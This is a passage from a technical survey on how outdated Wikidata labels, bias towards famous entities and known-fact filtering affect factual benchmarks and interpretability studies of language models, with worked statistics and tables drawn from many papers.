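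The highest misleading rate has a similar problem. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini's rate of 24.1% almost equals the drift score of 24.2%. If both figures were correct, the model would have given the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated label but to only 17% of the rest. More likely, the language model that compared the answers was inconsistent, sometimes treating two answers as the same in one comparison and as different in another.

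The lookup was also sometimes wrong, and reviewers accepted 89.5% of 105 sampled answers. If every lookup error made a valid label seem outdated, the lowest drift score would fall from 24% to about 14%. The score also includes labels that were wrong from the start.

Outdated labels do not always lower a model's score. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of −12.4 points on BoolQ, so its answers matched the old labels more often than the current facts. BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, and when Jiang and colleagues included the passages, seven of the eight models moved further towards the old answers. If a test takes its label from a text it supplies, the label stays correct for that task even if the facts change.

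None of the five benchmarks comes from Wikidata, so their drift scores can't be applied to Wikidata labels. A benchmark built from Wikidata would have a different mix of questions, and Wikidata's values can be out of date before anyone copies them.

### How late is Wikidata?

Wikidata changes when someone edits it, sometimes long after the event. For example, it still listed Roku's old headquarters years after the company moved. *WikiBigEdit* (2025), which collects successive changes to Wikidata to test knowledge editing, dates the facts behind those changes. Most of the facts fit the period in which the edit appeared, but many concern earlier periods.

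Wikidata can disagree with another source without being out of date. *Using Large Language Models for Knowledge Engineering (LLMKE)* (2023) reports that language models gave Exor as the parent organisation of Ferrari S.p.A., as Wikipedia did, while Wikidata had Ferrari N.V. The paper calls the Wikidata value outdated, but Ferrari N.V. is the group's holding company and Exor is a large shareholder in it, so the two answers may describe different levels of ownership.

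A researcher could measure the delay for one statement by subtracting the start date of the fact from the date of the edit that added it. *Wikidated 1.0* (2021) provides Wikidata's revision history with the time of each edit, and *WiDiff* (2026) extracts individual changes from that history. An average delay would need careful interpretation, because many late additions concern old facts that nobody had entered before. *TemporalWiki* (2022) also warns that an update to Wikidata does not necessarily reflect a change in the world.

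*WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024) is the best example of how to separate the two. It compares Wikidata on 4 January 2021 with Wikidata on 27 February 2023, and its rules use start and end dates to label each statement as new, obsolete or static. Cristiano Ronaldo's membership of Juventus is obsolete, his membership of Al-Nassr is new, and his place in the Portuguese national team is static. The rules exclude facts that were true only between the two dates, such as Liz Truss's seven weeks as British prime minister. They also discard a group of statements if the nature of any change is unclear.

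Of the 327,688 remaining updates, only 32,875 (10%) replaced one value with another. Almost all the rest added a new entity or gave an existing entity a property it had lacked. Counting every difference between two copies would therefore greatly overstate how many labels had become wrong.

A benchmark built from an older knowledge base can have many more outdated answers. WebQuestionsSP takes its answers from Freebase, which shut down in 2015. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less with Few-Shot Sequence-to-Sequence Semantic Parsing* (2023) moved the benchmark to Wikidata and reported that the answers to most of its questions had changed.

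### What date does a model's knowledge reflect?

Matching labels to a model requires knowing how recent the model's knowledge is, and the published cutoff can be misleading. For a model with public weights, the release date is a firm upper limit, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out, but the facts the model has learned may be much older.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimate a model's effective cutoff for a source, which is the date of the version that best matches the model. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, so the effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

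GPT-J, GPT-Neo and Pythia best matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training data, the Pile. RedPajama was trained on data that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but it best matched versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and the programs that remove duplicates often miss copies that differ slightly.

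This method dates the wording of whole pages, so it cannot show which office-holder a model will name. A page can keep most of its 2019 text after an editor changes the prime minister's name in its first sentence. The most edited pages may also have a different effective cutoff from pages about obscure people, which editors update less often.

A gap of a few months between a model's training text and the knowledge base can change a label. Ammar Khodja and colleagues chose January 2021 as the date of their older copy of Wikidata so that the new facts would not overlap with the Pile. That is ten months after the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia, and Yoshihide Suga replaced Shinzo Abe as prime minister of Japan in between. A model trained on the Pile may therefore answer "Abe" where the older copy of Wikidata has "Suga".

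Matching a benchmark's dates to the model's training data does not ensure that the model knows the facts. Before any edit, GPT-J gave the new value a higher probability than the old one in 44.6% of WikiFactDiff's replacement tests. In many of these cases it had probably learned neither value, since more than half of the distinct values are numbers, dates or other literals, such as exact populations. Editing methods still ranked in broadly the same order as on CounterFact, which uses invented changes, and ROME was the best overall.

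### Interpretability studies that put the date in the prompt

If the prompt names a year, the correct answer no longer depends on when the test takes place. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) paired Wikidata facts with years, in prompts typically like "In 2004, the president of South Korea was", to look for the parts of a model that handle time. Most of the years lie between 1999 and 2009, long before the tested models' training text ends, so later changes in the facts are not a concern.

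They searched for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered for dated facts but not for fixed ones. They found two in Llama 2 7B, which they call temporal heads. Switching both off lowered the average probability of the correct value from 29.7% to 25.6% on dated facts, but only from 61.8% to 61.7% on fixed facts, such as the colour inside a fruit.

The test set contains only 387 dated cases, and the averages hide large differences between kinds of fact. For Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the average probability fell from 35.4% to 26.0%. Nearly all of the fall came from national defence budgets, where the average dropped from 73.7% to 11.5%. Without that category, the overall average would have fallen only from 29.1% to 28.4%. The results for Llama 2 are somewhat more even, with falls of 5 points for presidents and 6 for chief executives, but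 the largest fall, 14 points, came from 33 questions about films.

Dating a question by year also creates ambiguous labels. Park and colleagues found that wrong presidents became more likely around changes of office, such as 2002–2003 and 2007–2008 in South Korea, and they attribute this to uncertainty in the model. But Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun each held office for part of 2003, as did Roh and Lee Myung-bak in 2008. Part of the apparent confusion in those years could come from labels that include only one of two valid answers.

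Another experiment restored parts of the activations after corrupting the prompt. The year had its strongest effect at the tokens of the subject's name, which suggests that the model combines the year and the subject into something like "South Korea in 2004". An interchange intervention on those tokens could therefore transfer the year along with the country. Researchers using dated prompts should give the base and the source the same year, or the expected answer may be unclear.

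### Remedies and what they cost

Wikidata's date qualifiers let a benchmark maker choose the value that was valid on a given day. *AKEW* (2024) uses the start dates in a September 2023 copy of Wikidata to find changes since April 2021. For each subject and property, it takes the value with the latest start date and the value with the latest start date before April 2021, and records an update if the two differ.

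This works only where editors have entered the dates. A missing end date may mean that the fact is still true or that nobody has recorded its end. WikiFactDiff treats such statements as open-ended by default, which is one reason it needs further rules to catch outdated ones. Dates can also be imprecise. The dataset card of *ptc benchmark* gives 1 January 2007 as the start of Daniël Termont's term as mayor of Ghent and 1 January 2018 as the date Mathias De Clercq succeeded him. Wikidata probably records only the years, which software then converts to 1 January.

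A dated prompt tells the model which date the label refers to. *Set the Clock* (2024) adds "as of year y, the answer is" to each question and includes example answers from that year. The paper notes that the extra text is unnatural and makes the model more expensive to run. Adding a date also changes the computation that interpretability researchers are trying to study. If temporal heads matter only when the prompt contains a date, a circuit found with dated prompts may not explain how the model answers undated ones.

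Adding dates does not necessarily make questions harder, though. *PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) built multiple-choice questions from a Wikidata copy of 20 July 2026, including 2,690 with a time or period taken from the qualifiers. Across 18 models, accuracy did not differ consistently between these temporal questions and comparable questions without dates. The paper also cites TempLAMA (Dhingra et al., 2022), an earlier set of dated questions, which revealed problems at both ends of the period that a model's training text covers.

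If the prompt has no date, the scoring can at least separate outdated answers from false ones, as DyKnow (Mousavi et al., 2024) does by grading answers as correct, outdated or incorrect. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) checked 1,000 answers and found that people agreed with only 67% of its "correct" grades. Agreement rose to 98% when the prompt also asked for the date the answer became true. The longer answer is easier to grade but less suited to interpretability tests that examine a single output token.

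A researcher can also take the labels from a frozen copy of the knowledge base that matches the model's training text. This makes the test repeatable, but each model may need a different copy. *TIME* (2025), for example, uses a copy from November 2024, which would suit few of the models discussed here. Wikidata also lags behind events, so a copy from March 2020 lacks changes that editors had not yet entered. A later copy includes late additions and corrections, so it is often better to use its date qualifiers to reconstruct the facts as of March 2020.

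The easiest remedy is to drop every property that can change, but this narrows what the test can show. According to *MuLan* (2024), models' representations carry information about whether a fact can change, and changeable facts are easier to edit. That study edited facts through the prompt, so the difference may not hold for methods that edit the weights, such as ROME. A benchmark limited to fixed facts, such as birthplaces and continents, could not test whether it does.

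Keeping only the questions a model answers correctly also removes many outdated labels, but an outdated label stays if the model gives the same outdated answer. In the British example, this filter would drop the question for the model that answers "Sunak" and keep it for an older model that answers "Johnson", so the two models would be tested on different sets of questions.

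## How much do results depend on testing famous entities?

Tests that use mostly famous entities tend to overstate how much a model knows and how simply its activations encode that knowledge. Models recall far fewer facts about obscure entities, and linear methods work best on relations whose facts are common in the training text. For knowledge edits, such tests may instead overstate how many errors the edits cause, because two studies found more errors after edits that involved popular entities.

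### Where the skew comes from

An entity can enter a benchmark only if someone has created an entry for it, and Wikidata covers some groups of people much better than others. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) examined about 6.5 million people in a copy of Wikidata from 6 August 2026. Women made up 28.7% of those with a recorded gender and 11.2% of the physicists. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but about 53% of the citizenship statements. The paper's figures are best read as approximate because some are inconsistent. For example, it says these countries are over-represented 5.5 times, although 53% and 14% give 3.8. In 2015, women made up 15.6% of the people with a known gender, according to *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015).

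Many entries are incomplete. Only 38% of the people in Kronk's data had a recorded citizenship, and about 36% had a recorded birthplace, so a benchmark that needs both can use at most about 36% of them. The gaps are not purely random, so the people who remain differ from those who drop out. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers on gaps in Wikidata, describes a long tail of entries with few properties.

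People from the countryside seem to be especially rare. Of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify, 2.5% were rural, compared with a worldwide baseline of 27.4%. Part of this difference may come from the method, which relied mainly on coordinates, because small villages are more likely to lack them in Wikidata. Editors may also enter the nearest town instead of the village.

Requiring names in several languages shortens the list further. In Kronk's data, 68% of people had a name in German, 54% in Spanish, 18% in Hindi and 5% in Swahili. A benchmark in English, Hindi and Swahili would lose at least 95% of the people, and those who remained would probably be internationally famous. The true loss could be higher, because every person in the data had an English name, so the query may have left out people without one.

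There is less evidence about historical periods. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) describes a recency gap, in which coverage depends on when something happened, and suggests that this gap matches what readers look for. Ripoll and colleagues found only one study that reported such a bias in Wikidata itself.

Testing famous people doesn't make a benchmark's labels wrong, and they would be a good sample if models treated famous and obscure people alike.

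### Are frequent facts easier to describe with a linear map?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that frequency in training data is connected with how a model represents facts, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model family with public training text. They used 24 factual relations from the Relations dataset, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive.

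For each relation, they approximated the model's computation with a linear formula, as Hernandez and colleagues had done:

$$\mathbf{o}\approx W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", **s** is the activation for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer, and **o** is the final activation, from which the model produces "trumpet". The matrix *W* describes how small changes in **s** affect **o**, averaged over eight examples of the relation, and **b** is a constant.

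A good formula should also work in reverse. The researchers used it to calculate how the activation for Miles Davis would have to change to make the answer "guitar", Cat Stevens's instrument. They made that change and checked whether the model answered "guitar". The share of successful changes is the relation's causality score, which resembles RAVEL's cause score.

Merullo and colleagues measured frequency by counting how often a subject and its value appeared in the same training sequence. For OLMo, they searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 names and terms. They then averaged the counts over all the facts in each relation and compared the averages with the causality scores.

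The table gives the correlations for three kinds of count. The intervals are not from the paper. They come from the standard formula for a correlation *r* over *n* independent points, with *n* = 24:

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

| What the researchers counted | Correlation with causality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and value together | 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.92 |
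| Subject | 0.66 | 0.35 to 0.84 |
| Value | 0.59 | 0.24 to 0.80 |

The link between causality and joint occurrences is clearly not due to chance. It is less certain that joint occurrences matter more than mentions of the subject alone, because the intervals overlap widely and the three counts are probably related. Including earlier versions of each model adds points to the graph but no new relations.

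Causality scores averaged more than 0.9 once the subject and value had occurred together about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The point in training at which a relation passed this threshold made little difference. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

These thresholds apply to the average fact in a relation, so they don't show that a linear map works for Paris and fails for a small town. The study compares relations such as "largest city of a country" and "constellation of a star", which differ in more than frequency. Some have far fewer possible values than others, and their subjects may be easier to recognise. Testing whether frequency is the cause would require retraining a model with more or fewer mentions of the same facts, which Merullo and colleagues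 considered too expensive.

They did find some evidence at the level of individual names. A regression used the quality of the linear maps to predict how often a value appeared in the training text. About 70% of its predictions were within a factor of ten, but its errors could be large. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the regression predicted 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

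A model can also recall facts for which no good linear map exists. Given five examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score was only 44%. A star and its constellation occurred together 21 times on average. Anyone who studied only common relations could conclude that models generally recall facts through linear maps, when they may recall rarer facts in some other way. The correlation between frequency and causality was also weaker for eight commonsense relations, at 0.42, perhaps because joint occurrences are a poor measure of how often text expresses common sense.

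### When a truth probe detects familiarity

Popularity can also affect a probe meant to measure something else. Some researchers train probes to tell a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. If the correct answers are mostly about famous entities, such a probe can do well by detecting whether the model is familiar with the entity.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, put 12,293 questions based on Wikidata to two models. They sorted the subjects into three groups by Wikipedia page views. Llama 3 8B answered 5% of the questions correctly in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular one. If *w* is a group's share of the questions and *a* is the model's accuracy on that group, the overall accuracy is:

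$$a=\sum_g w_g\,a_g$$

Llama would score 47% on a test that drew 90% of its questions from the most popular group and 10% from the least popular. It would score 10% if those proportions were reversed.

Cheang and colleagues then divided the wrong answers into two kinds. If a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a city that many texts mention together with him, they call the error associated. They call it unassociated if the model has no information about the person, as when it gives Portland as the birthplace of a Brenda Johnston. To tell the two kinds apart, they stopped attention from carrying information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers.

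The table shows how well several signals separated correct answers from each kind of error. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Signal | Llama 3 8B, unassociated | Llama 3 8B, associated | Mistral 7B, unassociated | Mistral 7B, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
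| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Page views come from outside the model and don't indicate whether a particular answer is true, but they were almost as good as the probes at detecting unassociated errors. On associated errors, page views did no better than guessing, and the probes lost most of their advantage over guessing. The probes therefore seem to detect mainly whether the model is using something it learned about the subject.

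A test on an ordinary mixture of errors would hide this weakness. About 84% of Llama's wrong answers were unassociated, so page views alone would reach an AUROC of about 0.81 (0.84 × 0.87 + 0.16 × 0.48). A truth probe that scored 0.81 on the same questions might be detecting only familiarity.

The attention probe succeeds on unassociated errors partly because the researchers used attention to sort the errors. Their threshold, the average change for correct answers, is also somewhat arbitrary. Many correct answers must fall below it, although the model presumably recalled at least some of them. The probe on the last token is better evidence because it does not use the quantity that defined the two groups.

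The same difficulty appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

### Does a knowledge probe measure more than popularity?

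*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) seems at first to contradict these results. It introduces KEEN, a probe that predicts how many questions about an entity a model will answer correctly from only the model's activations for the entity's name. Gottesman and Geva trained and tested KEEN on 3,472 entities, with about five questions each from Wikidata.

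Across six models, the KEEN probe's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, while Wikipedia page views correlated with it at 0.25 to 0.32. At most, the probe's predictions explained 46% of the variance in accuracy, and page views explained 10%.

The comparison puts page views at a disadvantage because Gottesman and Geva used raw view counts and the Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits. A few extremely famous entities have far more views than the rest, while accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line fits badly even if more popular entities reliably have higher accuracy. Cheang and colleagues avoided this problem by using AUROC, which depends only on the order of the entities.

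Gottesman and Geva also tried the logarithm of page views, with upper and lower limits. In a test on biographies written by Vicuna 13B, this raised the correlation with factual accuracy from 0.37 to 0.65, almost the same as KEEN's 0.66. They report that KEEN remained ahead in every other case but don't say by how much. KEEN therefore probably measures more than popularity, though the gap between 0.32 and 0.68 overstates the difference.

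Some of KEEN's advantage may come from recognising types of entity. In a more interpretable version of the probe, activations linked to words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy. If a model answers the standard questions about films more accurately than those about other subjects, the probe can improve its predictions by recognising films, without detecting how much the model knows about a particular film.

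Another experiment separated the model's familiarity with an entity from the entity's popularity in the world. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about 20 entities, one entity at a time. On average, the model's accuracy on the entity rose by 0.16 and KEEN's estimate rose by 0.18. Page views hadn't changed, so the probe had responded to a change in the model. But the training also exposed the model to the entity's name more often, so this experiment can't distinguish knowledge of facts from familiarity with the name.

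### What can word associations explain?

Researchers can also check a probe by giving it static word vectors, a much simpler source of information than a language model. These vectors assign each word a fixed list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it. Because the vector for "Paris" is the same in every sentence, a probe that succeeds with it must be using general associations in text, such as those with "French" and "Seine".

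Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this check to the places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had used for their probes on Llama 2. Barenholtz trained the same kind of probe on static vectors, averaging the vectors when a name had several words. Depending on the vectors, *R*² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for death years. Probes on Llama 2 7B reached about 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for death years.

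Part of Llama's lead comes from knowing which entity a name refers to. An average of the vectors for "Los" and "Angeles" can't distinguish the city in California from its Chilean namesake. Barenholtz therefore added entity vectors, which have a separate list of numbers for each Wikipedia article but are equally static. This table covers only entities with such a vector:

| Source of the probe's input | *R*² for latitude / longitude | Median error | *R*² for year of death | Median error |
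|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Entity vectors matched Llama 2 on death years within the margin of error, but Llama 2 located places much more precisely. The comparison favours the entity vectors in one respect, because Barenholtz matched each name to the right article, while a language model has to infer which entity the name refers to.

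A probe also needs less geographical knowledge to reach a high *R*² than the score suggests. Guessing that every place is at its country's average position gives an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated only 0.35 with the true latitude and 0.23 with the true longitude. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of training, every probe did worse on it than a constant guess at the continent's average position. A probe can therefore get a good score by recognising countries from their typical vocabulary, and most of the score can't be taken as evidence of an internal map.

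Barenholtz doesn't conclude that language models lack such maps, and the results can't show whether they do. The results concern only probes, so they don't apply to interchange interventions. A similar baseline would still be useful for probes on RAVEL's cities, because word associations should reveal a city's country, continent and language.

The study also offers weak evidence of a popularity effect. Only 63% of the historical figures had an entity vector, and those without one are probably less prominent. When Barenholtz retrained and tested the probes on only the figures with a vector, the median error for death years fell from 95 to 84 years for Llama 2 and from 133 to 124 for Pythia, but stayed at 175 for the GloVe word vectors. The language models' representations may be more accurate for better-known people, although figures with and without a vector could also differ in other ways,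 such as when they lived.

### Do edits to popular facts cause more errors?

Knowledge-editing methods can look worse when tested on well-known entities. The RippleEdits benchmark labels entities as popular or long-tail. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports that editing frequent entities leads to more logical reasoning errors, such as the model placing Paris in Japan but still in Europe. One possible reason is that the model has seen many more texts supporting the old facts about Paris than about a small town.

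In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the damage that updating a model's knowledge does to facts that should stay the same. They built FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts in which two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They trained four models, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, to accept false claims, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

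For each distance *d* from the changed fact, up to five steps, the researchers selected other facts that the model had answered correctly before. If there are *C* such facts and the model gets *F* of them wrong afterwards, the flip rate is:

$$\mathrm{FR}_d=\frac{F_d}{C_d}$$

In all four models, popular facts had a higher flip rate than unpopular ones. Changing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B and less regularly in the other models. Similar names explain little of the pattern because pairs of entities with very similar names made up less than 1% of all pairs, although their flip rate was 64%, compared with about 36% overall.

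This is consistent with the evidence that models know less about obscure entities, because Zhang and colleagues tested only facts that each model already knew. Obscure facts are less likely to be included in the test, but those that are included seem more likely to survive.

However, "popular" here describes the answer, and Zhang and colleagues measured it by how many facts in their network have that answer. The fact that an obscure village is in France counts as popular because France is the answer to many questions. In the paper, the score correlates positively with page views and with frequency in Wikipedia, but according to the page for the dataset, *FACTPROP*, it doesn't measure public familiarity. On that page, Apple Inc. has a score of 467 and apples, the fruit, a score of 4.

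The type of fact could therefore explain part of the result. Questions about countries often have the same few answers, while questions about people's mothers rarely share an answer. If training on false facts damages knowledge of countries more than knowledge of family members, popular answers will seem fragile even if popularity has no effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare popular and unpopular answers within the same relation.

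The updates were also very destructive. In one experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate was 94% for immediate neighbours and 75% five steps away. After 100 updates from CounterFact, the same model gave wrong answers to 90% of facts that shared no entity with the updates. In Wang and colleagues' earlier test, MEMIT edits lowered Llama 2 7B's score on neighbouring facts by only 4.4 points. The models and tests differ, but the gap is large enough that a pattern found with LoRA may not hold for methods such as MEMIT that target specific weights.

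Zhang and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by penalising changes in the model's answers to a small set of other facts during training. On Qwen3.5-9B, the average flip rate was 79.8% without this protection. It fell to 68.0% when the protected facts were popular, 71.6% when they were rare and 74.7% when they were chosen at random from facts outside the most connected part of the network. Rare facts therefore did better than the random selection, although they should have done worse if popularity alone determined how well a fact protects the others.

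## What changes when only facts the model knows are kept?

Keeping only the facts that a model gets right removes most wrong labels, but it also removes many obscure entities and means that each model is tested on different facts. It also doesn't guarantee that the model recalled the remaining facts. A model can often predict a person's country from the name alone, or complete a phrase without any information about the person it refers to.

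### How benchmarks select known facts

A knowledge filter keeps only the facts that the tested model answers correctly. MIB applies this rule to each example separately, while RAVEL and SAEBench use rankings.

Huang and colleagues built the Llama 2 7B version of RAVEL by keeping the entities on which the model was most accurate across all prompt templates, and the templates on which it was most accurate across all entities. The table shows what remained.

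| Entity type | Entities kept | Templates kept | Llama's accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 800 of 3,552 (23%) | 90 of 150 | 97.1% |
| Nobel laureate | 600 of 928 (65%) | 60 of 100 | 94.3% |
| Verb | 600 of 986 (61%) | 40 of 60 | 95.1% |
| Physical object | 400 of 563 (71%) | 40 of 60 | 94.3% |
| Occupation | 400 of 799 (50%) | 30 of 50 | 96.4% |
| All types | 2,800 of 6,828 (41%) | 260 of 420 | |

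Huang and colleagues chose how many entities to keep and set no minimum accuracy, so the filter removes a much larger share of the cities than of the objects. They also kept or dropped each city as a whole, so a city with one wrong label can stay if the model gets its other attributes right.

There can't be many cities with a wrong label that Llama doesn't repeat. If each of the six attributes has the same number of prompts, a city with one such label has an accuracy of at most 83%. If more than about 17% of the 800 cities had such a label, their average accuracy would be below 97.1%. Llama's own mistakes also lower the average, so the true share is probably much smaller.

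Karvonen and colleagues also used 500 entities and 90 templates for every model in SAEBench, so a weak model's test set may include many facts it gets wrong.

CounterFact's "known" set contains the 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers correctly. Researchers have often used it to study how models recall facts. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* that Meng and colleagues let the model add text to each prompt before answering. This made most prompts more fluent but turned eight of them into negative statements. One is "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the", which the model passes by answering "French".

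### Why researchers filter

Testing on facts the model doesn't know lowers every method's cause score without showing which method is better. Suppose a model places Gaborone in South Africa because it has never learned that the city is in Botswana. If a researcher swaps Gaborone's country into a prompt about Paris, even a perfect intervention will not produce "Botswana".

Huang and colleagues give another reason to test only on questions the model answers correctly. Methods may be biased in different ways when the model is wrong.

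The filter also removes most wrong labels, since a model that knows the true value won't answer with the false one. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 facts and 5% of its labels are wrong. The model knows 70% of the correctly labelled facts and repeats 10% of the wrong labels, perhaps because the same errors were in its training text. The filter then keeps 665 correct labels and 5 wrong ones, which lowers the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

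| | Before filtering | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 950 | 665 | 285 |
| Wrong labels | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 670 | 330 |

Only 5 of the remaining 670 labels are wrong, so label noise falls from 5% to about 0.7%. But the filter is a wasteful way to clean a benchmark, because 285 of the 330 facts it removed were labelled correctly.

For other cases, let *e* be the share of wrong labels, *k* the share of correctly labelled facts that the model knows, and *r* the share of wrong labels that it repeats. The error rate after filtering is:

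$$e'=\frac{e\,r}{e\,r+(1-e)\,k}$$

The filter lowers the error rate only if the share of wrong labels the model repeats (*r*) is smaller than the share of facts it knows (*k*). If the model knew 20% of the facts and repeated 10% of the wrong labels, 2.6% of the remaining labels would be wrong. If it knew 70% of the facts and repeated half of the wrong labels, 3.6% would be wrong.

How often a model repeats a wrong label depends on where the error came from. When Li's program stored the year a museum's building was constructed instead of the year the museum opened, models were unlikely to give the same answer. Errors are more likely to pass the filter if many websites have copied them from Wikidata or if they result from a plausible guess. For example, if a dataset's nationality labels were inferred from surnames, a model that makes the same inference will repeat the mistakes, and the filter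 will treat them as known facts.

The filter often removes facts about ambiguous names. Llama 2 13B favoured Portugal for Ronaldo, so the filter would remove the statement that Ronaldo represents Brazil. Facts with several valid answers are harder to catch. If the label for Marie Curie's field is "physics" and the model answers "physics", the fact stays in the test. An intervention that transfers her field into another prompt may still produce "chemistry", which is also valid but counts as a failure.

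### Which facts disappear

Keeping only the facts a model knows makes a test's bias towards famous entities worse, because models know less about obscure ones. Cheang and colleagues measured Llama 3 8B's accuracy at 5% for the least popular subjects and 52% for the most popular. At those rates, filtering would keep about 50 of 1,000 obscure facts and 520 of 1,000 popular ones, so the obscure share would fall from half to 9%.

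The results also apply only to questions the model answers correctly. A feature that controls the country in Llama's correct answers might have no effect when the model wrongly places Gaborone in South Africa. Studying why models make factual errors requires the examples that the filter removes.

### When a correct answer isn't recall

Keeping only the facts a model answers correctly still lets in some lucky guesses. If a model knows the continent of 70% of cities and guesses evenly among six continents for the rest, it will guess right for another 5%, so one in fifteen of the facts kept will be a lucky guess.

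A model can also answer correctly by relying on a shortcut. GPT-2 XL might complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored that fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues developed PRISM, a method for collecting separate examples of four types of prediction, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B.

| Type | Example from GPT-2 XL | Selection rule |
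|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | The prompt is the start of a Wikipedia sentence whose next word isn't capitalised or a number |
| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | The entity is real but little known, and the answer is among the model's top three for only one wording |
| Heuristics recall | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" | The entity is invented, the answer is in the top three for at least five wordings, and exactly one kind of shortcut fits |
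| Exact fact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | The entity is real and better known, the correct answer is in the top three for at least five wordings, and no shortcut fits |

The facts come from seven relations in LAMA, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work, and the wordings come from ParaRel. A popularity score of 1,000, based on Wikipedia page views in 2019, separates little-known entities from better-known ones.

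Saynova and colleagues tested for three shortcuts. The simplest is overlap between the subject and the answer, as when the model completes "San Salcos, the capital of" with "Sal". To detect guesses from a person's name, they asked the model in which country or city the name is common and looked for the original answer among its top ten predictions. To test whether the phrasing alone was enough to produce the answer, they replaced the subject with a word such as "he" or "it" and looked for the answer in the top ten again.

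A model can't have stored facts about invented entities, so its confident predictions about them can be used to check how many shortcuts these tests miss. For GPT-2 XL, the tests found exactly one kind of shortcut for each of 8,352 such predictions and none for another 1,771, so the miss rate was at most 17%. In one missed case, the model answered "philosophy" for the field of "Nina Schopenhauer", probably because it associated the surname with Arthur Schopenhauer.

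### How many of CounterFact's known facts are recalled?

Saynova and colleagues applied the same shortcut tests to the 1,209 known facts. The table compares the results with each subject's popularity. The numbers in the last column and in the row for entities without a score come from subtraction.

| Popularity score | Shortcut found | No shortcut found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
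| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| No score | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| All | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

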